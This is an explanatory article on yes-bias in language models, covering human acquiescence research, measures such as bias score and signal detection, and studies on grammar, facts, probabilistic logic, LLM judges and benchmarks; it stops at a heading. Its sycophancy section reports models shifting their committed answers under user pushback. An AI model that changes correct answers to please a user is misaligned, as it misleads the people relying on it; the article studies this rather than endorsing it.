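# Yes-bias in language models: the tendency to affirm whatever true/false question is asked

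## What yes-bias is and how it is measured

Yes-bias is the tendency of a language model to answer "yes" or "true" more often than the correct answers warrant. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For example, Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, answered "true" both when researchers asked "Is an albatross an organism?" and when they asked "Is an albatross not an organism?" The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses this pair, from experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, to illustrate how models contradict themselves.

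A model could give a single pair of answers like this because it favours "true" whatever the question, or because it overlooks the word "not". Adding a false proposition separates the two explanations. Asked whether an albatross is a mineral and whether it is not a mineral, a model that favours "true" answers "true" twice, while a model that overlooks "not" answers "false" twice. Measuring yes-bias therefore requires many questions whose correct answers are a known mix of "true" and "false". The term describes the behaviour and doesn't imply a cause.

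Some models show a no-bias instead. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts and found a lean towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports some models with a strong yes-bias and others with a strong no-bias on the same kind of task.

### Acquiescence in people

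Survey researchers found this bias in people decades before anyone could question a language model. They call it acquiescence, which Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, defined as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". In one kind of experiment he reviewed, people were told to guess which answers the experimenter had in mind, without being asked a question, and they guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". Other studies compared responses to a statement and its opposite. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion but only 42% disagreed with its opposite, though the two shares should match. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick put the average effect at about 10%.

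People acquiesce on factual questions too. They answer yes/no and true/false questions correctly more often when the right answer is "yes" or "true", and those who admit to guessing on a true/false question choose "true" more often than "false". Krosnick also found that a person's tendency to acquiesce is more consistent across sets of true/false questions (an average correlation of 0.37) than across sets of yes/no questions (0.16). This difference is a reason for caution in comparing studies of models, some of which ask for "yes" and others for "true".

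Acquiescence can make false beliefs look more common in surveys than they are. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, with a corrigendum in 2025), the political scientists Hill and Roberts showed respondents in the United States and China either a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation. Without acquiescence, both wordings should give the same estimate of how many people believe the rumour. On most questions, the estimate was higher when believers had to answer "true". Among Chinese respondents, the two estimates for the rumour that Barack Obama was born abroad differed by 43 percentage points. Hill and Roberts estimate that acquiescence inflates the measured incidence of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions by up to 50%.

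The strength of the effect among people who pay attention is less settled. The corrigendum reversed the original finding that less educated respondents acquiesce more. The survey company had coded 14 missing values for education as −3105, and the correlation changed sign when Hill and Roberts removed them. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a replication, traced the reversed correlation to inattentive and fraudulent respondents on a low-quality survey platform. On a better panel, the correlation disappeared and the average gap between the two wordings was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 15 on the original platform. The 10% that papers on language models often cite as the human benchmark is a rough average over respondents who varied widely in how carefully they answered.

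Most explanations of yes-bias in people are social. Some people are generally agreeable, others defer to an interviewer of higher status, and agreeing is polite. Krosnick adds an explanation based on effort, that people first look for reasons to agree and get tired before they look for reasons to disagree. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) offer a purely linguistic explanation, that "yes" may be the more common answer in the language children and adults hear and so becomes the default response. They propose testing this with language models, which learn from the distribution of words and have no social standing.

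The test is imperfect because models learn from text written by people, and that text already reflects their politeness. A model could learn a socially motivated "yes" from word frequencies alone. Developers then train most chat models on human approval, which is another source of social pressure.

### How a model arrives at a one-word answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a prompt ends with a question and an instruction to reply with one word, the answer depends almost entirely on a single step, in which the model assigns some probability to "yes" and some to "no". Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities.

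Researchers commonly turn those probabilities into a recorded answer in one of two ways. The first is to let the model write a reply and read it. Braun ended his prompts with an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No", and 99.4% of some 150,000 replies consisted of just one of those words. The second is to compare the probabilities directly. Bhatt and Ivanova added the probability of "Yes" with a space before it to that of "Yes" without one, since models treat the two as different tokens. They did the same for "No" and recorded the answer with the higher total.

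How the answer is read from the model can greatly change the measured bias. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" a probability of 0.45 on every question. A researcher who records the more likely word will count 100% "yes", while one who samples a word according to the probabilities will count about 55%. The same slight preference can therefore look like complete bias or almost none. Reading probabilities also produces a "yes" or "no" even when the model would have written "it depends" if left to answer freely.

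The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through a huge amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result, called a base model, continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Any lean towards "yes" in a base model must come from the text or from how the model generalises from it.

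Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests paired with good responses. This makes the model much more likely to answer what a user asks, and the share of example answers that begin with "yes" could bias it towards either "yes" or "no". Preference tuning usually follows, and pushes the model towards responses that human or automated raters prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people will favour. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted ratings. If raters like being agreed with, the model can learn to agree.

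To see what tuning does, Bhatt and Ivanova compared each base model with its tuned version at the same size, which holds the architecture and pretraining text constant. But the versions that developers publish under names like "Instruct" or "Chat" have often gone through both kinds of tuning, and for those models the comparison shows only the combined effect.

### Why yes-bias is not sycophancy

Preference tuning is also often suspected of causing sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards a view that the user has expressed or presumably holds. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with yes-bias, but testing for it requires a user with an opinion. In the sycophancy probe of *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, the user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is", followed by one of the options. The probe then separates replies that agree with the suggestion from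 replies that give another answer. A model can answer "true" to both albatross questions without being sycophantic, because neither question includes a user's opinion.

Leading questions make yes-bias harder to distinguish from a tendency to agree with the asker. "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" hints at what the asker thinks, so a "yes" might come from either tendency. Braun adds that with this wording, it is not always clear whether "yes" expresses agreement.

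Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured yes-bias and sycophancy within one experimental design on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For one set of questions, they gave the models short moral stories and asked in some runs whether the action was wrong and in others whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these questions, so a model that says "yes" more often than that has a yes-bias, and one that says it less often has a no-bias. To measure sycophancy, they replayed a conversation in which the model had already committed to an answer, with and without an added line of pushback from the user.

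Without a pushback line, the models leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at most 6.6 percentage points on the moral stories. With one, 37 of the 90 combinations of model and pushback line shifted clearly towards "no" and 9 towards "yes". The largest shift, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 26.4 points. Pressure from a user can thus make a model less likely to say "yes", so measuring sycophancy by counting "yes" answers would have given the wrong sign. Huang and Zhang found a shift in the same direction on arithmetic questions, which, unlike the moral stories, have agreed right answers. A user's fairly confident opposing opinion moved the balance on those questions 13.5 points towards "no" on average.

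### The measures and how they fit together

The simplest measure is the yes rate, the share of questions that a model answers with "yes". It is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that makes no mistakes will have a yes rate of 80% if 80% of the propositions are true. Researchers therefore prefer a balanced set, in which "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions, so a model that makes no mistakes has a yes rate of 50%.

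Bhatt and Ivanova turn the yes rate into a bias score, the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. It runs from −1, for a model that always says "no", to +1, for one that always says "yes". The formula agrees with the one that earlier researchers used for children. If Y stands for the yes rate, the share of "no" answers is 1 − Y, and so

bias score = Y − (1 − Y) = 2Y − 1.

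A yes rate of 55% is a bias score of +0.10.

More informative are two rates that keep true and false propositions apart. The hit rate, H, is the share of true propositions that the model affirms. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false propositions that it affirms. On a balanced set the yes rate is the average of the two, (H + F)/2, and putting this into the formula above gives

bias score = H + F − 1.

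Accuracy on the same set is (1 + H − F)/2. It depends on the difference between the two rates, while the bias score depends on their sum, so neither measure can replace the other. For example, random guessing with a fair coin and answering every question correctly both give a bias score of zero on average, but their accuracies are 50% and 100%.

High accuracy limits how large the bias score can be. On a balanced set, the score is twice the surplus of wrong "yes" answers over wrong "no" answers, as a share of all questions, so its size cannot exceed twice the error rate. A model with 98% accuracy on easy facts must have a bias score between −0.04 and +0.04. A small bias score on easy questions is therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves on hard ones.

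*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, instead uses total variation distance, which compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of correct ones. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in share for each possible answer. The measure also works for questions with three or four options. With two options on a balanced set, the "yes" and "no" shares are each off by |Y − ½|, so the distance is |Y − ½|, or half the absolute value of the bias score. It doesn't show whether the model favors "yes" or "no". On a set of reading-comprehension questions, for example, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B has a distance of 0.41, which means that its bias score is 0.82 in absolute value and that it could have said "yes" to either 91% or 9% of the questions.

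A different design does without an answer key. The researcher takes a proposition P and its negation, not-P, and writes y(P) = 1 if the model says "yes" to P and y(P) = 0 if it says "no". The quantity

y(P) + y(not-P) − 1

is +1 if the model affirms both, −1 if it rejects both, and 0 if it affirms exactly one, as a coherent answerer must. Exactly one member of every pair is true, so a collection of such pairs is a balanced set by construction. With n pairs there are 2n questions, of which the model affirms 2nY. The average of the quantity over the pairs is therefore 2Y − 1, the bias score again. Huang and Zhang's measure for the moral stories is the same formula with "wrong" and "acceptable" in place of a proposition and its negation.

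Written this way, the score is the share of pairs with two "yes" answers minus the share with two "no" answers. On the same scale, the 22% of people who agreed with both statements and the 10% who disagreed with both give a bias score of +0.12. The 52% who agreed with a statement and the 42% who disagreed with its opposite give +0.10 if everyone picked one of the two answers, since the other 58% must then have agreed with the opposite.

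The bias score can hide contradictions because it is a difference. A model that affirms both members of 20% of the pairs and rejects both members of another 20% scores zero, yet it contradicts itself on 40% of pairs. The score also depends on which statements the researcher starts with. A model that overlooks "not" affirms both members of a pair when P is true and rejects both when P is false. If all the original statements are true, this model scores +1 even though it has no tendency to say "yes". If half are false, it scores zero. Negation pairs are therefore a reliable measure of yes-bias only when the original statements are a mix of true and false.

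Studies of moral dilemmas and disputed legal clauses can measure yes-bias only because some measures need no answer key. Without known answers, however, researchers cannot calculate hit and false-alarm rates, so they cannot tell whether a model says "yes" because it is ignorant or despite what it has learned. A bias score, however it is obtained, also does not distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the option listed first in the prompt or for one of the verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these preferences for moral questions.

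Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers another way to separate knowledge from inclination. It assumes that each proposition produces in the answerer some amount of evidence for its truth. True propositions produce more on average than false ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The answerer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d'. The position of the cutoff, counted from the midpoint between the centres, is the criterion, c. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

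d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

A negative c means the model has a low cutoff for saying "yes". If H is 100% or F is 0%, z is infinite and the researcher has to apply a correction. This problem arises with strong models and short tests.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied signal detection theory to three language models over 168,000 trials in which they had to discriminate between factual answers. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, changed both the models' cutoff and their sensitivity, whereas a change in rewards moves only the cutoff in people. Two studies that run the same model at different temperatures may therefore get different results for both its bias and its sensitivity.

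### A worked example

A hypothetical model shows how the measures behave. On a balanced test, it answers 60% of the items correctly however they are phrased. On the other 40% it guesses, and says "yes" 90% of the time.

The model affirms the 60% of true propositions that it knows and 90% of the rest, so its hit rate H is 0.60 + 0.36 = 0.96. It affirms false propositions only when it guesses "yes", so its false-alarm rate F is 0.36. Its accuracy is (1 + 0.96 − 0.36)/2, or 80%, its yes rate is 66%, and its bias score is +0.32. Since z(0.96) is about 1.75 and z(0.36) is about −0.36, d' is about 2.1 and c is about −0.7.

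Suppose the model is given a statement and its negation for every item. On the 60% of items it can answer, it affirms one and rejects the other. On the other 40%, it guesses "yes" 90% of the time, so if its two guesses are independent, it affirms both statements with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It therefore affirms both members of 32% of all pairs and rejects both members of only 0.4%. Even if the guesses are not independent, the share of pairs it affirms twice must lie between 32% and 36%.

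Accuracy on a balanced set does not reflect this bias, because biased guessing loses as many correct answers on false items as it gains on true ones. If the model guessed "yes" and "no" equally often, H would be 0.80 and F would be 0.20, and accuracy would still be 80%.

Signal detection theory gives a different account of the same answers. A model with a d' of 2.1 and its cutoff at the midpoint would reach about 85% accuracy, so on this account the low cutoff lowers the model's accuracy by five points. The two accounts imply different effects from removing the bias, for instance by correcting the answer probabilities. H and F alone can't show which account is right.

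The bias score also depends on how much the model knows. It equals the share of items the model doesn't know times the difference between its rates of guessing yes and no, here 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.32. If the model knew 90% of the items and guessed the same way on the rest, the score would fall to +0.08. A researcher might conclude that a larger or better-trained model had lost its yes-bias when it had only guessed less often. The criterion also changes, but less, to about −0.5.

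The composition of the test has a larger effect than any of this. The table shows the same model, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, on three tests.

| True items in the test | Accuracy | Yes rate | Bias score | Bias score of a flawless answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 48% | −0.04 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 80% | 66% | +0.32 | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 84% | +0.68 | +0.60 |

The bias adds ten points of accuracy on a test with 80% true items and subtracts ten on a test with 20% true items. A model with unbiased guesses would score 80% on all three tests. In the top row, the bias score is close to zero even though the model says "yes" more than twice as often as it should. The formula H + F − 1 does not depend on the mixture and gives +0.32 in every row. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are therefore the figures to look for when a test is unbalanced. Accuracy alone, or a yes rate without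 the share of true items, is not enough to tell whether a model is biased toward "yes" or "no".

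## How often models say yes when the right answer is known

An answer key lets researchers separate a model's correct "yes" answers from its mistaken ones. In the best-known study of this kind, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used 80 English sentences, of which half were grammatical and half broke a specific rule. Between November 2022 and February 2023, they asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. The models were davinci-002 and davinci-003, both from the GPT-3 series, and ChatGPT.

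Dentella and colleagues reported accuracies (A) and yes rates (Y). Because the set is balanced, the formulas of the previous section give the hit rate, H = Y + A − ½, and the false-alarm rate, F = Y − A + ½.

| Model | Accuracy | Yes rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% | +0.20 |
| davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% | +0.78 |
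| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% | 82% | 68% | +0.50 |

Accuracy barely differs between the models, while the bias score varies almost fourfold. Signal detection analysis shows the same pattern. The sensitivity d' is 0.47 for davinci-002, 0.64 for davinci-003 and 0.45 for ChatGPT, so all three were poor at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Their criteria, where negative values indicate a bias toward yes, are −0.26, −1.30 and −0.69. Davinci-003 accepted 95% of the grammatical sentences, which on its own would suggest it had mastered English grammar, but it also accepted 84% of the ungrammatical ones.

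The models often changed their answer from one repetition to the next, and this hid part of the bias. When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence, the three models' combined yes rate rose from 74.7% to 85.0%. They also gave the sentences to 80 native speakers, who did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones.

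Dentella and colleagues offered two explanations for the bias and called both "mere speculations". The models might fall back on "yes" when the answer is unclear, or the bias might reflect the training text, in which grammatical English vastly outnumbers ungrammatical English. The second explanation would limit what the result means for other subjects, because learning that nearly all sentences are grammatical wouldn't make a model more likely to say "yes" to a question about albatrosses. The task is also ambiguous because a sentence is grammatical if it contains no fault, so a model that overlooks faults will answer "yes" even if it has no general bias toward that answer.

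### The dispute over what the grammar test measures

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that a speaker can form correct sentences without being able to describe the rules. They argued that asking whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests both a model's grammar and its understanding of the phrase "grammatically correct". They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then checked which of the two the model gave the higher probability. davinci-002 and davinci-003 favoured the grammatical sentence in nearly every pair. The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside one another, on which the human participants had also scored below chance.

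Hu and colleagues also disputed the answer key. For instance, it marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted sentences of that type. If those participants are right, some of the models' false alarms were correct answers.

Finally, they repeated the test with the instruction the human participants had seen, which was to respond with C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one. Davinci-002 still had a yes-bias, but davinci-003 no longer did, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 showed none. Both davinci models stayed near chance. For davinci-003, this is consistent with its estimated d' of 0.64, which would allow only about 63% accuracy even with the best possible cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants.

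Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) defended the original study briefly in *Reply to Hu et al*, and Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) did so at length in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*. Their main complaint was that Hu and colleagues had held people and models to different standards, because the people judged one sentence at a time while the models had a matching sentence for comparison. They looked for a single probability cutoff that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, about the same as the models' yes/no answers. For 13 open models, the best cutoffs classified between 55% and 61% correctly.

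They also had doubts about the repeated test. Hu and colleagues had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct because it ended in the right letter, and the test sentences had been online for some time, so newer models could have been trained on them.

Comparing matched sentences shows whether the model's probabilities reflect the grammatical difference when everything else is equal, and for most of these constructions they do. Scores based on a single cutoff also depend on other things that affect a sentence's probability, such as its length and the rarity of its words. The low scores therefore show that a sentence's probability alone is not enough to judge whether it is grammatical, but not that the model lacks knowledge of grammar. Neither measure can detect yes-bias, because the model never says "yes" or "no" in either. Only the yes/no question measures the bias, and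 the repeated test shows how much the result can depend on the prompt.

### Everyday knowledge

A model can likewise rank a true sentence above a false one and still affirm both. COMPS, a collection linguists made to test factual knowledge, pairs sentences such as "An iguana basks in the sun" and "A trolley basks in the sun". Bhatt and Ivanova turned these pairs into questions ("Does a trolley bask in the sun?") and drew a balanced set of 2,100, called COMPS-YNQ. They used the version of COMPS in which the false sentence names a randomly picked thing. Models can tell the true and false sentences apart most easily in this version.

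The second set, EWoK-YNQ, has 2,056 questions that a model can answer only from a short context. An example is "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" Replacing "easier" with "harder" changes the answer to "no". The questions cover 11 areas, including social interactions and physical relations.

Bhatt and Ivanova gave both sets to 16 models whose weights anyone can download, four each from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. They tested each model both with the question alone and with the question preceded by an instruction and two solved examples, one answered "yes" and one answered "no".

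When given only the question, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS-YNQ, but on EWoK-YNQ only Falcon did, while MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "no". Adding the instruction and examples made Falcon lean towards "no" on EWoK-YNQ and MPT lean towards "no" on COMPS-YNQ. The examples reduced the bias in every family except MPT, whose models were the smallest in the comparison and were trained on the least text.

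The four models in a family always leaned the same way on a given question set and prompt, although they differed in size and only half were instruction-tuned. The lean therefore seems to depend on the question, the prompt and something the family shares, such as its pretraining text. Bhatt and Ivanova concluded that the models lack the consistent yes-bias found in people, and took this as evidence that the human bias is mainly social.

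In their 2026 follow-up, Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 newer models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on four balanced sets. Two were versions of the earlier sets, a third asked about sums ("Is 2 plus 4 equal to 6?"), and the fourth, bAbI, tested reading comprehension. When the prompt included an instruction and two examples, the models leaned moderately towards "no" on the yes/no sets.

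They published exact figures for Llama 3.1 8B, and the table gives those for the instruction-tuned version. The size of the bias score is twice their distance measure. The last column shows how the errors divide between wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, which can be calculated from accuracy and the size of the bias.

| Question set | Accuracy | Size of bias score | Share of errors in the more common direction |
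|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (COMPS) | 86.3% | 0.07 | 63% |
| Short contexts (EWoK) | 75.0% | 0.24 | 74% |
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | 86.6% | 0.26 | 99% |
| Arithmetic | 78.8% | 0.32 | 88% |

The model is about as accurate on COMPS as on bAbI, but its wrong answers on COMPS are spread over both words, while almost all of those on bAbI are the same word. The base version had bias scores between 0.37 and 0.82 in absolute value, and on each set at least 89% of its errors were in one direction.

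These results bear most directly on factual questions, and they come from models with no more than 70 billion parameters. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) COMPS is the closest to a plain test of facts, and the tuned Llama model is less biased on it than on the other tests.

### Reasoning about what is probable

The best evidence for larger and more recent models comes from tests of logic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, which Hasan, Greff and Grissom published in July 2026, covers 29 models and 14,320 questions about words like "probably" and "might". In one question, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asked whether it is true that he might be there. The correct answer is "yes". In another, it is told that he might be at the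 party and asked whether it is probable that he will be, and the correct answer is "no". Hasan and colleagues also asked each kind of question in a negated form, such as "Is it false that…?", which reverses the correct answer.

Each model has two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and one on questions whose correct answer is "no". The measure of bias is the first minus the second, which equals the bias score if the model always answers. The main score, the competence floor, is the lower of the two accuracies. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that flips a coin has a floor of about 0.5. The floor equals the average of the two accuracies minus half the absolute difference between them, so a model can raise it by improving its average accuracy or by being less biased.

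| Model (developer) | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (Alibaba) | 94% | 10% | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (DeepSeek) | 95% | 22% | +0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 74% | 64% | +0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 67% | 87% | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 57% | 82% | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 46% | 80% | −0.34 |
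| Granite 3.2 8B (IBM) | 29% | 89% | −0.60 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (Google) | 23% | 90% | −0.66 |

Of the 29 models, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Only nine had a floor above 0.5, and seven of those leaned towards "no". Overall accuracy was a poor indicator of these imbalances. Granite 3.2 8B answered 61% of all questions correctly, but fewer than a third of the questions whose correct answer was "yes".

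Larger models were usually less biased, but the direction of the bias could change with size. In the Qwen 3 family, the bias scores from the smallest model to the largest are +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17. Bhatt and Ivanova's finding that models in the same family lean the same way does not hold here. The bias also varied with the question pattern. On the easiest pattern, from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes", while on the two hardest patterns the models split almost evenly.

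Part of the strongest models' bias toward answering no comes from the negated questions. Bias scores can be calculated separately for each question form from the published figures. On plain questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scores +0.02, which is close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores +0.35. On negated questions, they score −0.51 and −0.15. A user who asks Opus whether a conclusion is true would therefore not see the bias toward no that the table suggests, and a user who asks Sonnet would see a stronger yes-bias than the table suggests.

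Small changes to the negation had large effects. Opus said "yes" to 10% of questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and to 66% of those that began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". For Sonnet, the figures were 24% and 85%. The answer key treats the two kinds of wording as equivalent, but in ordinary English "Is it not correct that he will come?" can invite a "yes" that means "he will". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this and left both "not" wordings out of their main scores. But they included "Does it not follow that…?", which can be read the same way, and accuracy on it fell to 29%. Some of the strongest models' errors may therefore come from reading the question differently from the answer key rather than from bad logic. A model that reads the question this way gets both the "yes" and the "no" items wrong, so the problem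 lowers its accuracy more than it distorts its bias score.

Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible and scored only the first word of the answer. Their results cover quick answers to puzzles that contain all the necessary information, and don't show how the same models answer from memory or after reasoning.

### True and false claims

Studies that test models on true and false claims often give accuracy separately for each kind. The difference between the two accuracies is again the bias score.

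*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested models on arithmetic word problems and bAbI in true/false form. On the word problems, GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better when the correct answer was "false", Gemma and a smaller Llama did better when it was "true", and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. On bAbI, the GPT models did better on "false" items, while Gemma again did better on "true" ones. Most of the models reasoned better on bAbI when the statement was true, so the GPT models' lean towards "false" arose between the reasoning and the final choice.

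The order of the options also matters. In an extreme example, *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B on statements about pictures, about half of which were true. The model called 74% of the statements true when the prompt listed "true" first and 98.5% when it listed "true" second.

Fact-checking results also suggest a lean towards "true". In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), GPT models and GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, were generally more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The proposed reason, much like the second explanation for the grammar result, is that true claims are more likely to appear in training text. If this is right, the bias is partly a reasonable guess, because after many mostly true statements the next one is likely to be true. But that guess lowers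 accuracy on a test with many false claims.

Yes-bias is much weaker when the model can read the evidence. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), models read a full court decision and judged whether a one-line summary of it was supported, refuted or not found in the text. They recognised between 89% and 100% of the supported summaries, and all but one model exceeded 90% accuracy overall. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.2% of the summaries that the decision contradicted but 9.6% of those whose claims it didn't mention, and every model showed a gap in the same direction. On this evidence, models rarely affirm what a text contradicts but are more likely to affirm plausible claims that it leaves out. The situation is similar when a user asks a factual question without supplying a source.

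A model can also say yes too often because it applies the question's criterion loosely. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B marked 65.7% of the statements in one collection as worth fact-checking, when the correct share was 26.5%. The model accepted 90% of the statements that deserved a check and 57% of those that didn't, which gives a bias score of +0.47 after adjusting for the mix of the two kinds. The smaller Gemma 3 1B scored +0.22. But whether a claim is worth checking is a matter of degree, so these results can't distinguish a low standard for check-worthiness from a tendency to say yes.

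### Models as judges of other models

Developers now routinely use one language model to grade the output of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grader has to accept or reject each output, so any yes-bias distorts the grades.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled all the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the hit rate) but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback (the false-alarm rate), which gives a bias score above +0.7.

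Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On such a mix, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, while a program that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) and accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). It had the lowest bias score of the 14 models (+0.30), but its accuracy on this mix works out to about 82%.

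The size of the distortion depends on how good the graded model is. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the judge will report a share of

θH + (1 − θ)F.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, under this relation, a judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. The two kinds of error cancel when θ = F/(F + 1 − H). With H = 0.96 and F = 0.75, a model whose outputs are 92.5% valid scores 94%, and one whose outputs are 50% valid scores 86%. Their scores differ by only about 9 points, though the true gap is 42.5.

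Solving the equation for θ gives a corrected score, but H and F have to come from outputs that people have labelled. The correction divides by H − F, which is 0.21 in this example, so an error of one point in the judge's reported score becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected one. Jain and colleagues fitted a version of this model to all 14 judges at once, using human labels for five feedback writers. This cut the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. Their method assumes that a judge's rates stay the same whichever model it grades, which they call a strong assumption.

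Taking a vote among judges doesn't remove a bias they share. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected raised that to only 30.9%.

Jain and colleagues studied a single task, and invalid feedback on code can be hard to recognise. As with ungrammatical sentences, a judge that misses the fault will accept the item, so part of the bias is a failure to see what is wrong. Other judging tasks also show exceptions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), models checked whether responses violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, by as much as twenty to one in Fanar's case, while ChatGPT did the opposite. These are counts of errors, which depend on how many violations the set contains, so they are weaker evidence of the direction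 of a judge's bias than hit and false-alarm rates would be.

### When the test rewards the bias

A model that leans towards "yes" gets an inflated score on a test with many "yes" answers. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) combined four sets of medical questions in Swedish. One set, translated from the English PubMedQA, has 1,000 questions about medical research to answer with "yes", "no" or "maybe", and a disproportionate number of the correct answers are "yes". The paper found that many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe", and that this raised their scores. Newer models tended to have a weaker yes-bias and to score lower.

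Llama 3.1 70B scored highest on the translated questions, at 56.8%. OpenAI's o3 scored 40.6%, even though it beat the Llama model by 16 to 32 points on each of the other three parts, which are multiple-choice questions about clinical medicine. This affected the overall ranking because the translated questions make up 37.5% of the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 75.6%, ahead of o3 with 73.6%. Without the translated questions, o3 scores about 93% and GPT-4 Turbo about 89%, which puts GPT-4 Turbo in sixth place.

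The bias doesn't fully explain the low scores. GPT-4o got 27.9% on the translated questions, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options, and the older GPT-3.5 did worse. Losing a yes-bias could not by itself push a model below chance. Moëll and colleagues also counted badly formatted answers as wrong and noted flaws from the translation, and they call this the least reliable part of their benchmark.

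Some fact-checking sets have the opposite imbalance. The claims from 2024 in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) include 470 false ones and 30 true ones, so a program that always answered "false" would be right 94% of the time. Even a slight lean towards "true" causes many errors on such a set. A model that affirmed 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones would label 27 true claims and 47 false ones "true", so nearly two thirds of its "true" verdicts would be wrong. The three open models in the study did much worse on true claims than on false ones, which the paper attributes mainly to the imbalance.

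### The range of sizes

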